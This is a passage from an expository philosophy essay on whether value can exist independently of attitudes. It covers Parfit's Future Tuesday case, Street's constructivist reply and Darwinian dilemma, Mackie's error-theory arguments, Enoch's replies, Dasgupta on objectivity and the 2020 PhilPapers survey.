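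Heylighen's account suggests a more promising reply, that some changes are good or bad for an organism because it has to keep working in order to exist. The defender can say this without claiming that low entropy is good in itself. Drought is bad for an oak even if nobody wants the oak to live, and a botanist can find this out by experiment. In this limited sense, facts about physical organisation settle a question about value.

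They still don't settle what anyone else should do. A gardener can agree that rain is good for bindweed and pull it up anyway. A tumour's cells take in sugar and multiply, but its survival gives the doctor no reason to spare it. Hewitt had similar difficulty explaining why Anna's toothache should matter to Ben, though she could at least point to how the toothache feels. Bindweed may feel nothing. Floridi would say that the gardener has a very small reason to leave the plant alone, which her other reasons outweigh. That may be so, but it depends on his claim that existence is good, which he hasn't established.

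### What an instrument could detect

Value of this kind would stay the same if people's attitudes changed, because ice melts in the same way however anyone feels about it. A whole community could be wrong about it, and it could exist without minds, although on Heylighen's account it could not exist without organisms or something like them. Proposals differ on whether it depends only on the thing itself. Floridi thinks that a stone's minimal value depends only on the stone, but water is good for an oak only because of what oaks are like and how dry the soil is.

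Physical order is easier to measure than the other kinds of value discussed so far, but it is also the hardest to show to be value. An agent with a thermometer and a heat meter could pass both tests for tracking entropy, since its readings would change when the ice melted but not merely because the agent preferred water. If it also took high entropy to be bad, however, it would be in much the same position as the agent that called every yellow vase beautiful. It might spoil the family's food by unplugging the freezer to avoid adding 260 J/K to the total entropy of the water and kitchen, and its readings would not show that this was a mistake.

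## Value that holds whatever anyone thinks or wants

A reason is whatever counts in favour of doing something. A dark cloud, for example, is a reason to take an umbrella only for people who would rather stay dry. A gardener can agree that rain is good for bindweed and still see no reason to water it. Some philosophers claim, though this is disputed, that other facts about value give a person a reason to act even if acting would get her nothing she wants.

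### The man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about what he will feel on any future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds that day's pain as much as anyone would. If he needs an operation, he will choose a very painful one next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he is the one who will feel it.

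Most people think this man is making a mistake. Parfit's explanation was that he has a reason to avoid future agony whether or not he now cares about it. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, Parfit thought we can grasp this in the way we grasp that 1 + 1 = 2. The case supports an argument against theories that base all reasons on what people want:

1. The man has a reason to avoid agony next Tuesday.
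2. Nothing he now wants gives him that reason, and nothing he would want if he knew all the facts and reasoned without error would give it to him either.
3. If reasons came only from what a person wants, or would want under those conditions, he would have no such reason.
4. Some reasons therefore do not come from what a person wants or would want.

The second premise covers theories like Railton's. The man has felt pain on many Tuesdays, so he knows what he is choosing, and a fully informed version of him might still not care. A defender of Railton could predict that such vivid knowledge would make anyone care, but Parfit needs only the possibility that someone would stay indifferent.

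A better reply is that when Tuesday comes, the man will want the pain to stop. If his future wants also give him reasons, he has a reason now to choose the pain on Wednesday. This is the same advice Parfit would give, but it is based on an attitude. Someone who gives this reply accepts that reasons can go beyond present wants, but need not accept attitude-independent value.

*Nietzsche and the hope of normative convergence* reports Parfit's claim that without objective truths about reasons, nothing matters. *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a book of replies by his critics, takes its title from this claim. Hare would have answered that people would go on caring about the same things. Parfit could agree, since he meant that nothing would matter independently of whether people cared about it.

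### Street's reply

Sharon Street answered Parfit in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She thinks we are sure the man is wrong partly because we have imagined him only in outline. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, describes the two ways she fills in the details.

In one version, the man's concerns change at midnight. On Monday he books the agonising operation, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. If he expects this on Monday, he will have to prevent himself from cancelling, perhaps by asking the surgeon to ignore his calls. It is almost as though someone else takes over his body every Tuesday. We may then be troubled because the Monday man makes somebody suffer against that person's will, rather than because he is wrong about his own good.

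In the other version, the man never minds Tuesday's pain, whether before, during or after it. Street calls him Indy and supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history made him this way. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him. Once we picture this in detail, his choice to have the operation on a Tuesday looks quite sensible, because it will bother him least that day.

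The blog post objects that Indy has a different experience on Tuesdays. In a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded his pain. So perhaps he doesn't care what day it is, and simply prefers to have his pains when they don't make him suffer. To test this, the post imagines a machine that can give him either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday. The Tuesday suffering would feel exactly as it would on any other day, even if the machine had to convince him that it was Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man did at the start.

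The test is fair and restores much of the original certainty, but it also makes the case less useful for showing that agony is bad independently of all attitudes. If the machine's victim suffers in the ordinary way, he presumably wants the suffering to stop, and a critic can say that this desire is what makes it bad. If he doesn't mind at all, like Indy, it is no longer clear that anything bad is happening. The realist has to add something like Hewitt's view of pain and then show that the felt badness isn't itself an aversion.

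Street generalizes from Indy to all "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values fit together and fit the facts. She denies that they are making any mistake. The hardest example for her is Allan Gibbard's version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer and has no false or inconsistent beliefs. On Street's view he may have most reason to torture people, although the rest of us have every reason to stop him. This is much harder to accept than her verdict on Indy, because Caligula's victims still suffer however fully we describe him, whereas a fuller description of Indy removes the suffering from his case.

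### A beautiful world that nobody sees

Parfit's claim is about independence from attitudes. Agony needs a mind, so even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a world without minds could contain value. Moore defended that stronger claim in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He was answering Henry Sidgwick, who thought it irrational to aim at producing beauty that no human being could ever contemplate.

Moore asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, sunsets and the sea, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived or could live in either world, so nobody can enjoy the one or be disgusted by the other. Moore thought it was still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that if we had to choose, we ought to do what we could to produce it. He later came to doubt this, and wrote in *Ethics* (1912) that nothing seemed to be intrinsically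 good unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

The experiment is hard to carry out because a reader who pictures the mountains is looking at them in imagination. She may prefer the beautiful world because she enjoys the picture. She could also prefer it without thinking it has any value of its own, like O'Neill's subjectivist who wants the rainforests to outlast us.

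Spohn takes the opposite view and holds that nothing would be valuable in a world that contained only stars and stones. They might all disappear into a black hole and, as he puts it, "nobody cares". Yet he thinks a tomato would still be red in a world with no one to see it, since being red is different from looking red to somebody.

Moore could reply that being beautiful, like being red, may differ from looking that way to somebody. If it does, the mountains could keep their beauty when nobody is there. Spohn's remark that nobody would care doesn't answer this, because they disagree about whether value requires someone to care. His example also removes pain along with valuers, so Hewitt would agree that a world of stars and stones contains nothing good or bad. To learn whether value needs valuers, we would have to imagine a simple animal that felt pain but had no attitude towards anything,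 not even its pain. People who think the animal's pain would be bad can agree with Spohn about the stones and with Parfit about agony. Others will doubt that such a feeling would be pain at all.

### Mackie's argument from disagreement

Mackie, whose account of projection was meant to explain why people believe in objective values, also gave two arguments that there are none. One starts from the fact that people disagree about morality:

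1. Moral codes differ a great deal between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. One possible explanation is that everyone perceives the same objective values, but most people perceive them badly.
3. Another is that people's moral beliefs reflect the ways of life they take part in.
4. The second explanation is better.
5. We therefore have some reason to doubt that there are objective values.

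Mackie gave the example of monogamy, which he thought people approve of because they live in monogamous societies, rather than living that way because they first saw that it was right. He knew that scientists also disagree, but they usually do so because they are drawing uncertain conclusions from too little evidence. He did not think this explains why people disagree about monogamy.

He was also unimpressed by the reply that all societies share a few basic principles and apply them in different circumstances. He thought people often judge a thing right or wrong because something about it immediately appeals to or repels them, without consulting a general principle.

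The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Explaining a belief by the way people live doesn't show that there is no fact for them to be right about. In Clara's town, the brothers who inherit the land have an obvious motive for thinking the custom fair. That motive could explain their belief if there were no fact about fairness, but it could also keep them from seeing such a fact. The argument is stronger when neither side is ignorant or obviously biased. Farnam Street mentions Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham, who disagreed about what we ought to do although nobody could accuse either of being confused.

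The argument from disagreement has least force against the claim that agony is bad, because hardly anyone denies it. But everyone hates being in agony, which easily explains the agreement without objective value. If disagreement is weak evidence against objective value when bias can explain it, the same reasoning makes this agreement weak evidence for objective value.

### Mackie's argument from strangeness

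Mackie's other argument, which he called the argument from queerness, is about what objective values would have to be like and how anyone could know about them:

1. An objective value would guide action by itself. Anyone who knew about it would have a reason to pursue it, and a motive for doing so, whatever else she wanted.
2. Nothing else that we know of in the universe is like this.
3. To detect such a thing, we would need a special faculty unlike perception, inference or any other way we have of knowing things.
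4. We can explain why people believe in objective values without supposing that there are any.
5. So we have good reason to think that there aren't any.

Mackie said an objectively good thing would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. He also found it mysterious how values could be connected with ordinary facts. If someone hurts a dog for fun, we say the act is wrong *because* it is cruel. Mackie asked what in the world this "because" refers to. We can see the dog's injuries and the person's enjoyment, but we don't see anything that links them to wrongness.

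The first premise claims both that objective values would motivate everyone who knows about them and that a fact can count in favour of an act regardless of what the agent wants. A realist can give up the first claim. Parfit's man, for example, is supposed to have a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony even though it doesn't move him. But Parfit can't give up the second claim, which Mackie would also call strange.

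### Reasons for belief

Mackie thought the best reply for his opponents was to find other things that are equally strange but that we can't do without. The most discussed candidates today are reasons for belief. If Ruth looks out and sees wet pavements and people with umbrellas, she has a reason to believe it is raining, even if she has planned a picnic and would much rather not believe it. Cuneo and others have turned this into an argument:

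1. If it is too strange for a fact to count in favour of an action whatever anyone wants, it is also too strange for a fact to count in favour of a belief whatever anyone wants.
2. But some facts do count in favour of beliefs in this way.
3. So the strangeness of such facts is not a good enough reason to reject them.

Mackie offered his arguments as reasons to believe that there are no objective values. Anyone who denies the second premise must accept that his arguments give us no such reasons, because denying it means denying that there are any reasons for belief.

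The philosopher Thomas Kelly points out that evidence can give people a reason to believe something even when they don't want to know about it. If someone would rather not know how a film ends and a stranger on the bus gives the ending away, she still has a reason to believe it. This is a problem for a critic who tries to base reasons for belief on wants by saying that evidence matters to people because they want to believe what is true. That explanation works for a detective who wants to find the murderer, but not for someone who wanted no belief about the ending.

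The critic does better to say that evidence is only probability. Umbrellas on the street make it more likely that it is raining, which is no stranger than smoke making fire more likely. On this view, Mackie's arguments can make his conclusion probable without any further fact that we *ought* to believe it. This position is consistent, but it implies that a person who looks at all the evidence for rain and believes in sunshine violates no requirement, except perhaps one that she or her community happens to care about.

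Even if the comparison succeeds, it only removes a general objection to reasons that don't depend on wants. It gives no particular support to the claim that Tuesday's agony is such a reason. Beliefs also have an obvious standard to meet, since they are supposed to be true, but it is less obvious that wants have one. The dispute about Parfit's man is about whether they do.

### What deliberation needs

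David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), tries to give a positive reason for believing in such facts. He starts from the way many scientists and philosophers defend belief in things that nobody can see. We believe in electrons because our best explanations of what we observe have to mention them. Enoch thinks that explaining is not the only project that can justify belief in what it requires:

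1. If a project is one we can't reasonably give up, and it can't succeed without our believing in certain things, we have good reason to believe in those things.
2. Deliberating about what to do is such a project.
3. Deliberation can't succeed unless we believe that some answers to the question "What should I do?" are correct, and that our wanting them does not make them so.
4. So we have good reason to believe that there are such answers.

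Enoch distinguishes deliberating from picking. A shopper facing two identical boxes of cereal just picks one. But a student deciding between law and philosophy deliberates. She asks which she has more reason to choose, and she feels that she could get it wrong. She may take her wants into account, including the fact that she hates contracts, but she treats this as one consideration among others and can still ask whether it ought to count.

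One objection is that needing to believe something doesn't make it true. A climber may need to believe he will reach the other side of a crevasse in order to jump it, but his belief doesn't make the crevasse narrower. Enoch replies that belief in electrons faces the same problem. We need the world to be explicable if we are to explain it, but we have no independent guarantee that it is. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a theory that mentions electrons predicts what instruments will record and can turn out to be wrong. Deliberation provides no comparable check on whether there are reasons.

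It is also doubtful that the student needs to believe as much as Enoch thinks. She needs to believe that there is a better and a worse answer, but she might take the better one to be the answer she would endorse after learning more about both subjects and thinking carefully. She could be wrong about which answer that is, and looking for it would feel like discovery. As Enoch would point out, she can still ask why her later opinion should have any authority, but it isn't clear that everyone who deliberates has to ask this.

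Parfit's man can also deliberate. He may compare hospitals, believing that there is a correct choice, and then book the operation for Tuesday. So if Enoch is right, deliberating commits the man to thinking that there are facts about what he should do, but not to accepting the particular fact Parfit says he is missing.

### Can we measure value apart from our own valuing?

Alan Goldman has a more practical objection. He argued in 2008 that objective value, if it existed, would come in degrees, and more of it would give people stronger reasons. We ought then to produce as much of it as we can, but hardly anyone tries to. We also have no way of measuring how much there is, apart from how we ourselves value things.

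Goldman thinks this is so even for pleasure and pain, the candidates that most people find plausible. Suppose we measure how bad a pain is by its intensity. Many people will want to adjust the result, saying that a burglar's misery in prison is less bad than the same misery in an innocent man, and that pleasure in someone's humiliation is worth less than pleasure in a friend's success. Goldman argues that once we adjust for what people deserve and what they are pleased about, we are no longer measuring value from the experience alone. We have to consult our own values to decide how large the adjustment should be. He thinks becoming more impartial doesn't help, because a completely impersonal point of view would make all values disappear instead of revealing the objective ones.

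The part about producing as much value as possible is the weakest. People can also respond to value by cherishing or respecting things, and the fact that most people don't pursue an aim doesn't prove that they shouldn't. Hewitt would also refuse to make Goldman's adjustments, as she did with the torturer's pleasure, so she would measure only the intensity of the feeling.

The difficulty about measurement is more serious. Value could exist even if we couldn't measure it, just as rooms had temperatures before anyone had a thermometer. But people came to trust thermometers because different devices, based on mercury, gas and electrical resistance, gave matching results. Our only instruments for measuring value are valuers. When two people's judgements match, they may have detected the same value or may just have similar attitudes, and we have no other kind of instrument to check their judgements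 against.

Still, Parfit's example needs very little measurement. The man has to compare more of his own pain with less of it, so what anyone deserves is not at issue. If objective value were limited to simple comparisons like this one, Goldman's objection would not show that it didn't exist. But objective value would then settle few of the questions people argue about.

### Dasgupta on what "independent of us" means

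All these arguments take "objective" to mean independent of something, usually people's attitudes. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, argues that such a definition is incomplete and relies on a further claim about how we ought to think.

Dasgupta uses the offside rule in football as an example. Whether a striker is offside depends on where the players were standing when her teammate passed the ball, not on what the referee thinks or wants. But people invented the rule, and they have changed it. In 1866 it concerned the third-last opponent, and now it concerns the second-last. A referee who applied the 1866 rule today could say something true about the players and still be using the wrong concept, which is wrong only because people prefer the modern game. Dasgupta concludes that a judgement is fully objective only if its truth doesn't depend on us and its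 concepts are the right ones for reasons that don't depend on us either. "Electrons have negative charge" may meet both conditions, if the world itself is divided into electrons and other things.

But what could make some concepts the right ones? Dasgupta borrows an example from Nelson Goodman. Imagine geologists who sort stones by whether they are "grue". A stone is grue if it is green and someone first observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. These geologists can make as many true statements as we can, but they seem to be dividing up the world in the wrong way. David Lewis and Ted Sider would say that green is a "natural" property and grue is not, and that it is right to think in terms of natural properties. Dasgupta's reply has several steps:

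1. The grue geologists could have a word of their own, "gright", for thinking in terms of properties like grue.
2. Our concepts are then right but not gright, and theirs are gright but not right.
3. If there is only one correct way to think, something must favour being right over being gright.
4. If we point to some further feature that our concepts have, the geologists can point to a matching feature of theirs, and the same question arises again.
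5. So what favours our concepts has to be a basic fact about what is correct, which no other kind of fact explains.

Normative facts are facts about what is correct, or about what there is reason to do or think. If Dasgupta is right, objectivity itself requires a basic normative fact.

He then applies this to the word "us". To call something independent of us, we have to draw a line between ourselves and the rest of the world. Whether a figure is square seems to depend only on the figure. But a person looking at it has the odd property of being such that the figure has four equal sides and four equal angles. We count that as a fact about the world, but another community might count it as a fact about the viewer, and would then say that squareness depends on the viewer. We would find this absurd, but unless there is a correct place for the line, calling something "independent of us" means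 only that it falls on the other side of the line we happen to draw.

Value supplies more ordinary examples than the square. Suppose a headache is bad because of a felt aversion. Whether its badness depends on an attitude may then depend on whether we classify felt aversions as attitudes or as feelings. Two people could agree about everything that happens in the sufferer's mind and still give different answers. On Dasgupta's view, one of them can be right in more than a verbal sense only if there is a basic fact about how we ought to classify mental states.

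The same goes for the complaint that it is arbitrary for the man's concern to exclude Tuesdays. Suppose he has a word, "wain", for pain on any day except Tuesday, and he cares equally about all his future wain. It may seem odd to him that we group wain with what happens on Tuesdays. The natural answer is that pain is the right concept here and wain is a gerrymandered one, like grue, but that is already a claim about how he ought to think.

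Dasgupta's argument makes it harder for Mackie to contrast strange values with an ordinary world that is objective but not strange. If the ordinary world is objective only because of basic normative facts, someone who rejects all such facts must give up the objectivity of electrons as well as that of values. Dasgupta doesn't believe in basic normative facts and accepts this result. He allows that some judgements are objective in a thin sense, which depends on where we happen to draw the line between ourselves and the world.

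The thin sense may be enough for many purposes. Once two people agree on what counts as an attitude, they can ask whether a headache would still be bad if nobody had any attitude towards it, and the answer won't be trivial. A physicist may also doubt that there must be a fact about correct thinking for electrons to exist independently of what anyone thinks. Dasgupta would agree that the thin sense is one use of "objective", but would say it leaves out the idea of describing the world as it is in itself.

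### How philosophers divide

Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in October and November 2020 for *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed the survey. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62 per cent of those who answered the question about moral realism accepted it or leaned towards it, and 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. Philosophers were much more evenly divided about aesthetic value, which 44 per cent thought objective and 41 per cent thought subjective.

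"Moral realism" can mean many things. A researcher quoted under the heading *I think there’s enormous variation in what people mean by “moral realism”* is confident that philosophers interpreted the question in different ways, but doubts that the differences were extreme. A more detailed question, which 1,024 people answered and which allowed more than one answer, gives a better idea of how many share Parfit's view.

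| View of morality | Share | Does moral truth depend on attitudes? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalism | 27% | Usually not, and moral facts are not natural facts |
| Naturalist realism | 32% | In some versions, since wants are natural facts too |
| Constructivism | 21% | Usually yes, because it follows from the standpoint of those who value things |
| Expressivism | 11% | Moral judgements express attitudes |
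| Error theory | 5% | There is no moral truth |

Parfit's view is closest to non-naturalism, Street's is a form of constructivism and Mackie's is the error theory. Most of these philosophers call themselves realists, but only about a quarter clearly favour Parfit's sort of realism. A theory like Railton's counts as naturalist realism, and on his account what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie would want.

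The figures may not represent philosophers in general. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, over half of the respondents worked in the United States, and 80 per cent described their tradition as analytic. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that the majority view is likely to be true, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Among people who had also taken the earlier survey in 2009, most views had shifted by less than two percentage points.

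The division also bears on Mackie's argument from disagreement. If disagreement among informed people showed that there is no fact about the matter, there would be no fact about whether objective values exist, and Mackie could not be right that they don't. He might answer that philosophers disagree about this because the arguments are difficult, not because they live differently. But a realist can say the same about at least some moral disagreements.

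### What would count as evidence

By definition, a thing's attitude-independent value stays the same however people's attitudes towards that thing change. A whole community could be wrong about this value, even if its members were fully informed and reasoned perfectly. Whether the value could exist without minds depends on what has it, since an unseen mountain can exist without minds but agony can't. The value can also depend partly on other things, as the example of penicillin showed.

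Lonnie learned from experience to stop drinking milk, but Parfit's man can't learn from his operations in the same way. When he has one on a Tuesday, he may bitterly regret the booking that day, but it hurts exactly as much as he expected, and by Wednesday he is ready to make the same choice again. If he is wrong, his mistake isn't about anything he could discover by having the operation.

His judgements might still differ from his wants. Suppose he reads Parfit and decides that he ought to move the operation to Wednesday, though he still doesn't care about Tuesday's pain. If the surgeon then offers a better anaesthetic that makes Tuesday the less painful day, he decides that he should keep the original date. His judgements now depend on which day would be more painful, not on what he cares about, so he passes both tests for tracking if more pain really is worse. Someone who doubts that more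 pain is worse independently of anyone's attitudes will say only that he is tracking pain. His opinion may also come from his neighbours, who all dislike pain on Tuesdays.

Stronger evidence would come from judges whose wants differ from ours. Suppose we found an isolated group of people who had never cared about future Tuesdays and who had concluded by themselves, after long reflection, that this was a mistake. Neither their wants nor their neighbours' opinions would easily explain that conclusion. If instead they reasoned as well as we do and saw nothing to correct, Street's view would look better, though Parfit could still say that they had missed something. Nobody has found such people, and the people whose judgements we can study all descend from animals that avoided pain on every day of the week. Street argues separately that this history should make realists doubt their judgements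 about value.

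## Whether evolved judgement could track attitude-independent value

A mother who thinks she should feed her baby will usually feed him, and a baby who eats is more likely to grow up and have children. If children tend to inherit whatever made their mothers think this way, the belief will become more common. This would explain the belief without settling whether mothers really should feed their babies. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that such explanations leave believers in attitude-independent value with two bad options.

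Street begins with judgements that people accept almost everywhere, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return favours. People could instead have thought that a favour was a reason to harm whoever did it, or that kinship was a reason to attack. Animals with such tendencies would have left few descendants, which is a good explanation of why these views are rare. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others that have groomed them or shared food with them.

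Street thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than beliefs. Much later, humans became able to put such a pull into words and question it, and they sometimes decide to resist it. But if humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that they should kill infants fathered by others, and our considered views about infanticide would probably be different too. Street calls these evolutionary claims speculative, but her argument depends on their being roughly right.

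### Luck or a scientific explanation

A realist may say that natural selection had nothing to do with the truth about value. Street compares this with setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could then arrive only by luck. There are so many possible value judgements that she thinks most of ours would probably be wrong. If a mother is right that she should feed her baby, it is a coincidence that the belief selection gave her is true.

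The realist may say instead that selection favoured people who could recognise what they had reason to do. Parfit suggested to Street that selection may have favoured this ability in humans as it favoured long necks in giraffes. She calls this the tracking account and points out that it is a scientific claim, so it has to do better than its rivals. She proposes a rival, the adaptive link account, on which value judgements helped our ancestors by getting them to act in useful ways, whether or not the judgements were true. A reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot pan also produces useful action, but without any judgement.

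Some of our ancestors fed their young, and more of their children survived as a result. According to the tracking account, they fed them because they recognised a truth, that parents should feed their young. According to the adaptive link account, they fed them because they felt that they should.

Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler, as it needs no independent truth about value, and partly because it shows more clearly how the advantage arises. A mother who failed to notice a leopard could lose her baby, but it is hard to see what she would lose by failing to notice a moral truth if she still fed him. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, agrees that believing in a duty to care for one's children helps people to reproduce, and that believing in it only if it is true gives no further advantage. Street adds that her account explains tendencies many people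 now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. That tendency probably helped our ancestors, but few realists would say that people have it because outsiders really matter less.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Such an account could identify what is good for a baby with the baby's health. Mothers who noticed what kept their babies healthy would have raised more of them, so selection could well have favoured noticing it. But this explains only how mothers came to recognise what makes a baby healthy, not how anyone came to recognise that goodness consists in health. Street thinks that knowing the latter would have been even less use to our ancestors.

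### The argument in probabilities

Probabilities help to show what Street's argument can establish, though she doesn't use numbers herself. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), which applies such arguments to AI, adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose a woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief may still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

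The odds on a belief compare the chance that it is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 9 to 1, for example, mean a 90 per cent chance that it is true. When we learn that someone holds a belief, we can revise the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance she would believe it if it were true) ÷ (chance she would believe it if it were false)

Suppose that Nadia has a baby, and compare two of her beliefs. The figures are invented, and both beliefs start with even odds.

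| | "He is hungry" | "I should feed him when he is hungry" |
|---|---|---|
| Old odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Chance she believes it if true | 90% | 99% |
| Chance she believes it if false | 10% | 99% |
| New odds | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Chance that it is true | 90% | 50% |

Nadia's belief that her baby is hungry is good evidence that he is, because she would probably not have it otherwise. If Street is right, selection would have led her to believe that she should feed him whether or not it was true, so her believing it does not change the odds that it is true. If selection tracked the truth slightly, the odds would change only slightly. Suppose the odds start even, and she has a 99 per cent chance of believing it if it is true and a 90 per cent chance if it is false. Her belief would then raise the odds to 1.1 to 1, or a probability of about 52 per cent.

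The calculation doesn't show that most of our value judgements are false, because the odds may already have been good. Street reaches her more sceptical conclusion by adding that there are a huge number of possible value judgements, so one that we held for reasons unrelated to the truth would probably be false. If only one in a hundred of them were true, the odds would start at 1 to 99 and stay there. A realist who starts at 99 to 1 can stay there too, but she has to say why she is so confident. If her answer is another value judgement, we can ask why she is confident in that one.

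### When a truth could not have been otherwise

We can easily say how likely Nadia would be to think her baby hungry if he weren't, because babies are sometimes hungry and sometimes not. The corresponding probability for her value judgement is harder to make sense of. Whether she should feed him on a particular morning can vary, since a doctor may have told her not to before an operation. But many realists think that the most basic value truths could not have been otherwise. On their view, if a baby's hunger is a reason to feed him, it is a reason in every possible situation.

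In that case, there is no possible situation in which Nadia's basic belief is false. To calculate the chance that she would hold it if it were false, we usually take the chance that she holds it and it is false, and divide by the chance that it is false. Here both chances are zero, and zero divided by zero has no definite value.

We could treat the probabilities as measures of someone's confidence. A pupil may be unsure whether 7,919 is prime, although the answer could not have been different. If her calculator displays "prime" whatever number she types, its answer should not make her more confident, even though 7,919 is prime. She can discover the fault by typing 8, which she knows is not prime. But we can't test our value judgements this way without assuming the answers to some value questions.

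Another approach is to hold the truth fixed and ask how easily our beliefs could have been different. If killing helpless infants is always wrong, people who had evolved like lions might have been mistaken about it. This works less well for Nadia, whose belief could not easily have been different, because almost any animals whose young depend on their parents for food will evolve to feed them. But that isn't enough to make her belief a response to the truth, since the faulty calculator could not easily have displayed anything but "prime" either.

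### Enoch's reply

David Enoch treats Street's dilemma as one version of a more general problem. *Enoch on The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism (Part 2)* (2010), a blog post, describes his example of Bill, most of whose beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are true. This would be an astonishing coincidence unless something connected Bill with the village, such as a friend who once lived there. Realists like Parfit can't explain a match between our judgements and value facts in this way, because they think value facts don't cause anything. They also deny that our judgements create those facts.

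Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, proposes an explanation in which the facts and the judgements match although neither causes the other:

1. Selection tends to give creatures judgements that favour their survival and reproduction.
2. Survival is at least somewhat good.
3. Judgements that favour survival therefore tend to favour something good.
4. So it is no coincidence that many of our value judgements are at least roughly true.

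Philosophers call this a third-factor reply because a third factor, here survival, connects the judgements with the facts. Two clocks in different towns may agree without either affecting the other, because people set both by the same radio signal. Survival plays the role of the signal when Nadia judges that she should feed her baby. She makes this judgement because feeding babies helped them survive, and she is right because it is good for her baby to survive.

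The obvious objection is that the second step is itself a value judgement, and one that selection would have given us whether or not it was true. Intelligent ants might think that an individual's survival has value only if it helps the colony. They could argue that the colony's growth is good, that selection led them to favour it, and that their judgements are therefore reliable. Their argument has the same form as Enoch's, but they and Enoch can't both be right about the value of an individual's life. Street has since compared realists who think their own values are the true ones to people who insist they have won a lottery but have no independent reason to think so.

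Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the reply is for. When we explain how Bill came to be right about the village, we assume that he is right. Enoch can likewise assume that survival is good to explain how people who evolved by natural selection could make true judgements. But this doesn't help people whom Street has persuaded to doubt their value judgements, since they would have to trust one of those judgements first. In the calculation, Enoch starts with high odds that survival is good.

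Realists often answer that we also have to use our eyes to check whether our eyes are reliable. That is true, but the check can show that our eyesight is poor. The best explanation of how we came to see fires and predators refers to them, as Street points out, but the best explanation of why we value survival doesn't have to refer to survival being good. Enoch can accept that some luck remains, because selection might have favoured something worthless. He thinks one coincidence is easier to accept than a separate one for every true judgement.

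Skarsaune gives a similar reply that starts from pleasure and pain. Selection led our ancestors to seek nourishing food by making it pleasant to eat, and because they enjoyed it, they came to think it good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, selection both made eating this food good for our ancestors and led them to believe that it was. The reply also works for creatures with different tastes, since whatever they evolved to enjoy would usually be good for them.

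Skarsaune allows that pleasure may not be good. If it isn't, he says, most of our value judgements are probably false, and a realist can accept that. This answers the charge of begging the question better than simply assuming that pleasure is good, but it doesn't tell us whether pleasure is good. It also explains only part of what Nadia believes. She may enjoy seeing her baby thrive, which would make feeding him good for her. But most people think she should feed him even at three in the morning, when she would much rather sleep, because of what hunger is like for him.

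### Correcting evolved judgements by reflection

People don't accept every tendency they inherit. Skarsaune mentions Christians who reject repaying ill with ill, followers of Nietzsche who don't admire altruism, and the many people who deny that outsiders count for less. A realist might conclude that reflection can correct for the effects of selection, much as a sailor with a compass can correct for wind and tides.

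Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But she argues that people who reflect on their values have no independent source of information, because they can only assess some value judgements in the light of others. If selection distorted nearly all of them, the judgements people use to make corrections are as unreliable as the ones they correct. Similarly, comparing the clocks in a house can show that one has stopped, but if the family set them all by a watch that was an hour slow, the comparison won't reveal the error.

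People can use their evolved abilities for purposes other than those that selection favoured. Our ancestors had no use for astrophysics, yet people can do it, and perhaps people discovered moral truths in a similar way. Street replies that astrophysics grew out of more basic abilities to learn about physical surroundings, and that selection favoured those abilities because they gave our ancestors true beliefs. If our ability to recognise moral truths also grew out of a more basic ability to recognise value, the realist has to explain where that basic ability came from. Street thinks it would have to be complex and specialised, and therefore about as unlikely to have arisen by accident as the human eye.

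Reflection is more promising if selection distorted only some of our judgements. Dale and Saad cite François Jaquet's 2022 argument that people are not justified in holding values that stem from a tendency to favour their own species. Someone who accepts this can still rely on other judgements, such as that pain is bad, when deciding how to treat a pig. Dale and Saad think arguments against all our values at once are arguably the least plausible, because rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs.

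### Is felt value an exception?

If badness is part of how hunger feels, as Hewitt claims, then Nadia doesn't need a special ability to detect it. Selection gave people an unpleasant feeling that got them to eat when they needed food, and they know how it feels because they have it. Nadia is very likely to think that her hunger feels bad if it does, and very unlikely to if it doesn't. Her belief is therefore good evidence, unlike the belief in the right-hand column of the table.

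Street says that pain is one of the strongest temptations to be a realist about value. She argues against this temptation with the case of someone who comes to enjoy the sensation of pain, and evolution makes that case harder for the realist to answer.

A realist who says the sensation is still bad for this person has to explain how we know that. Creatures that enjoyed the feeling of breaking their bones would not have survived long, so natural selection would have led us to think the sensation is bad whether or not it is.

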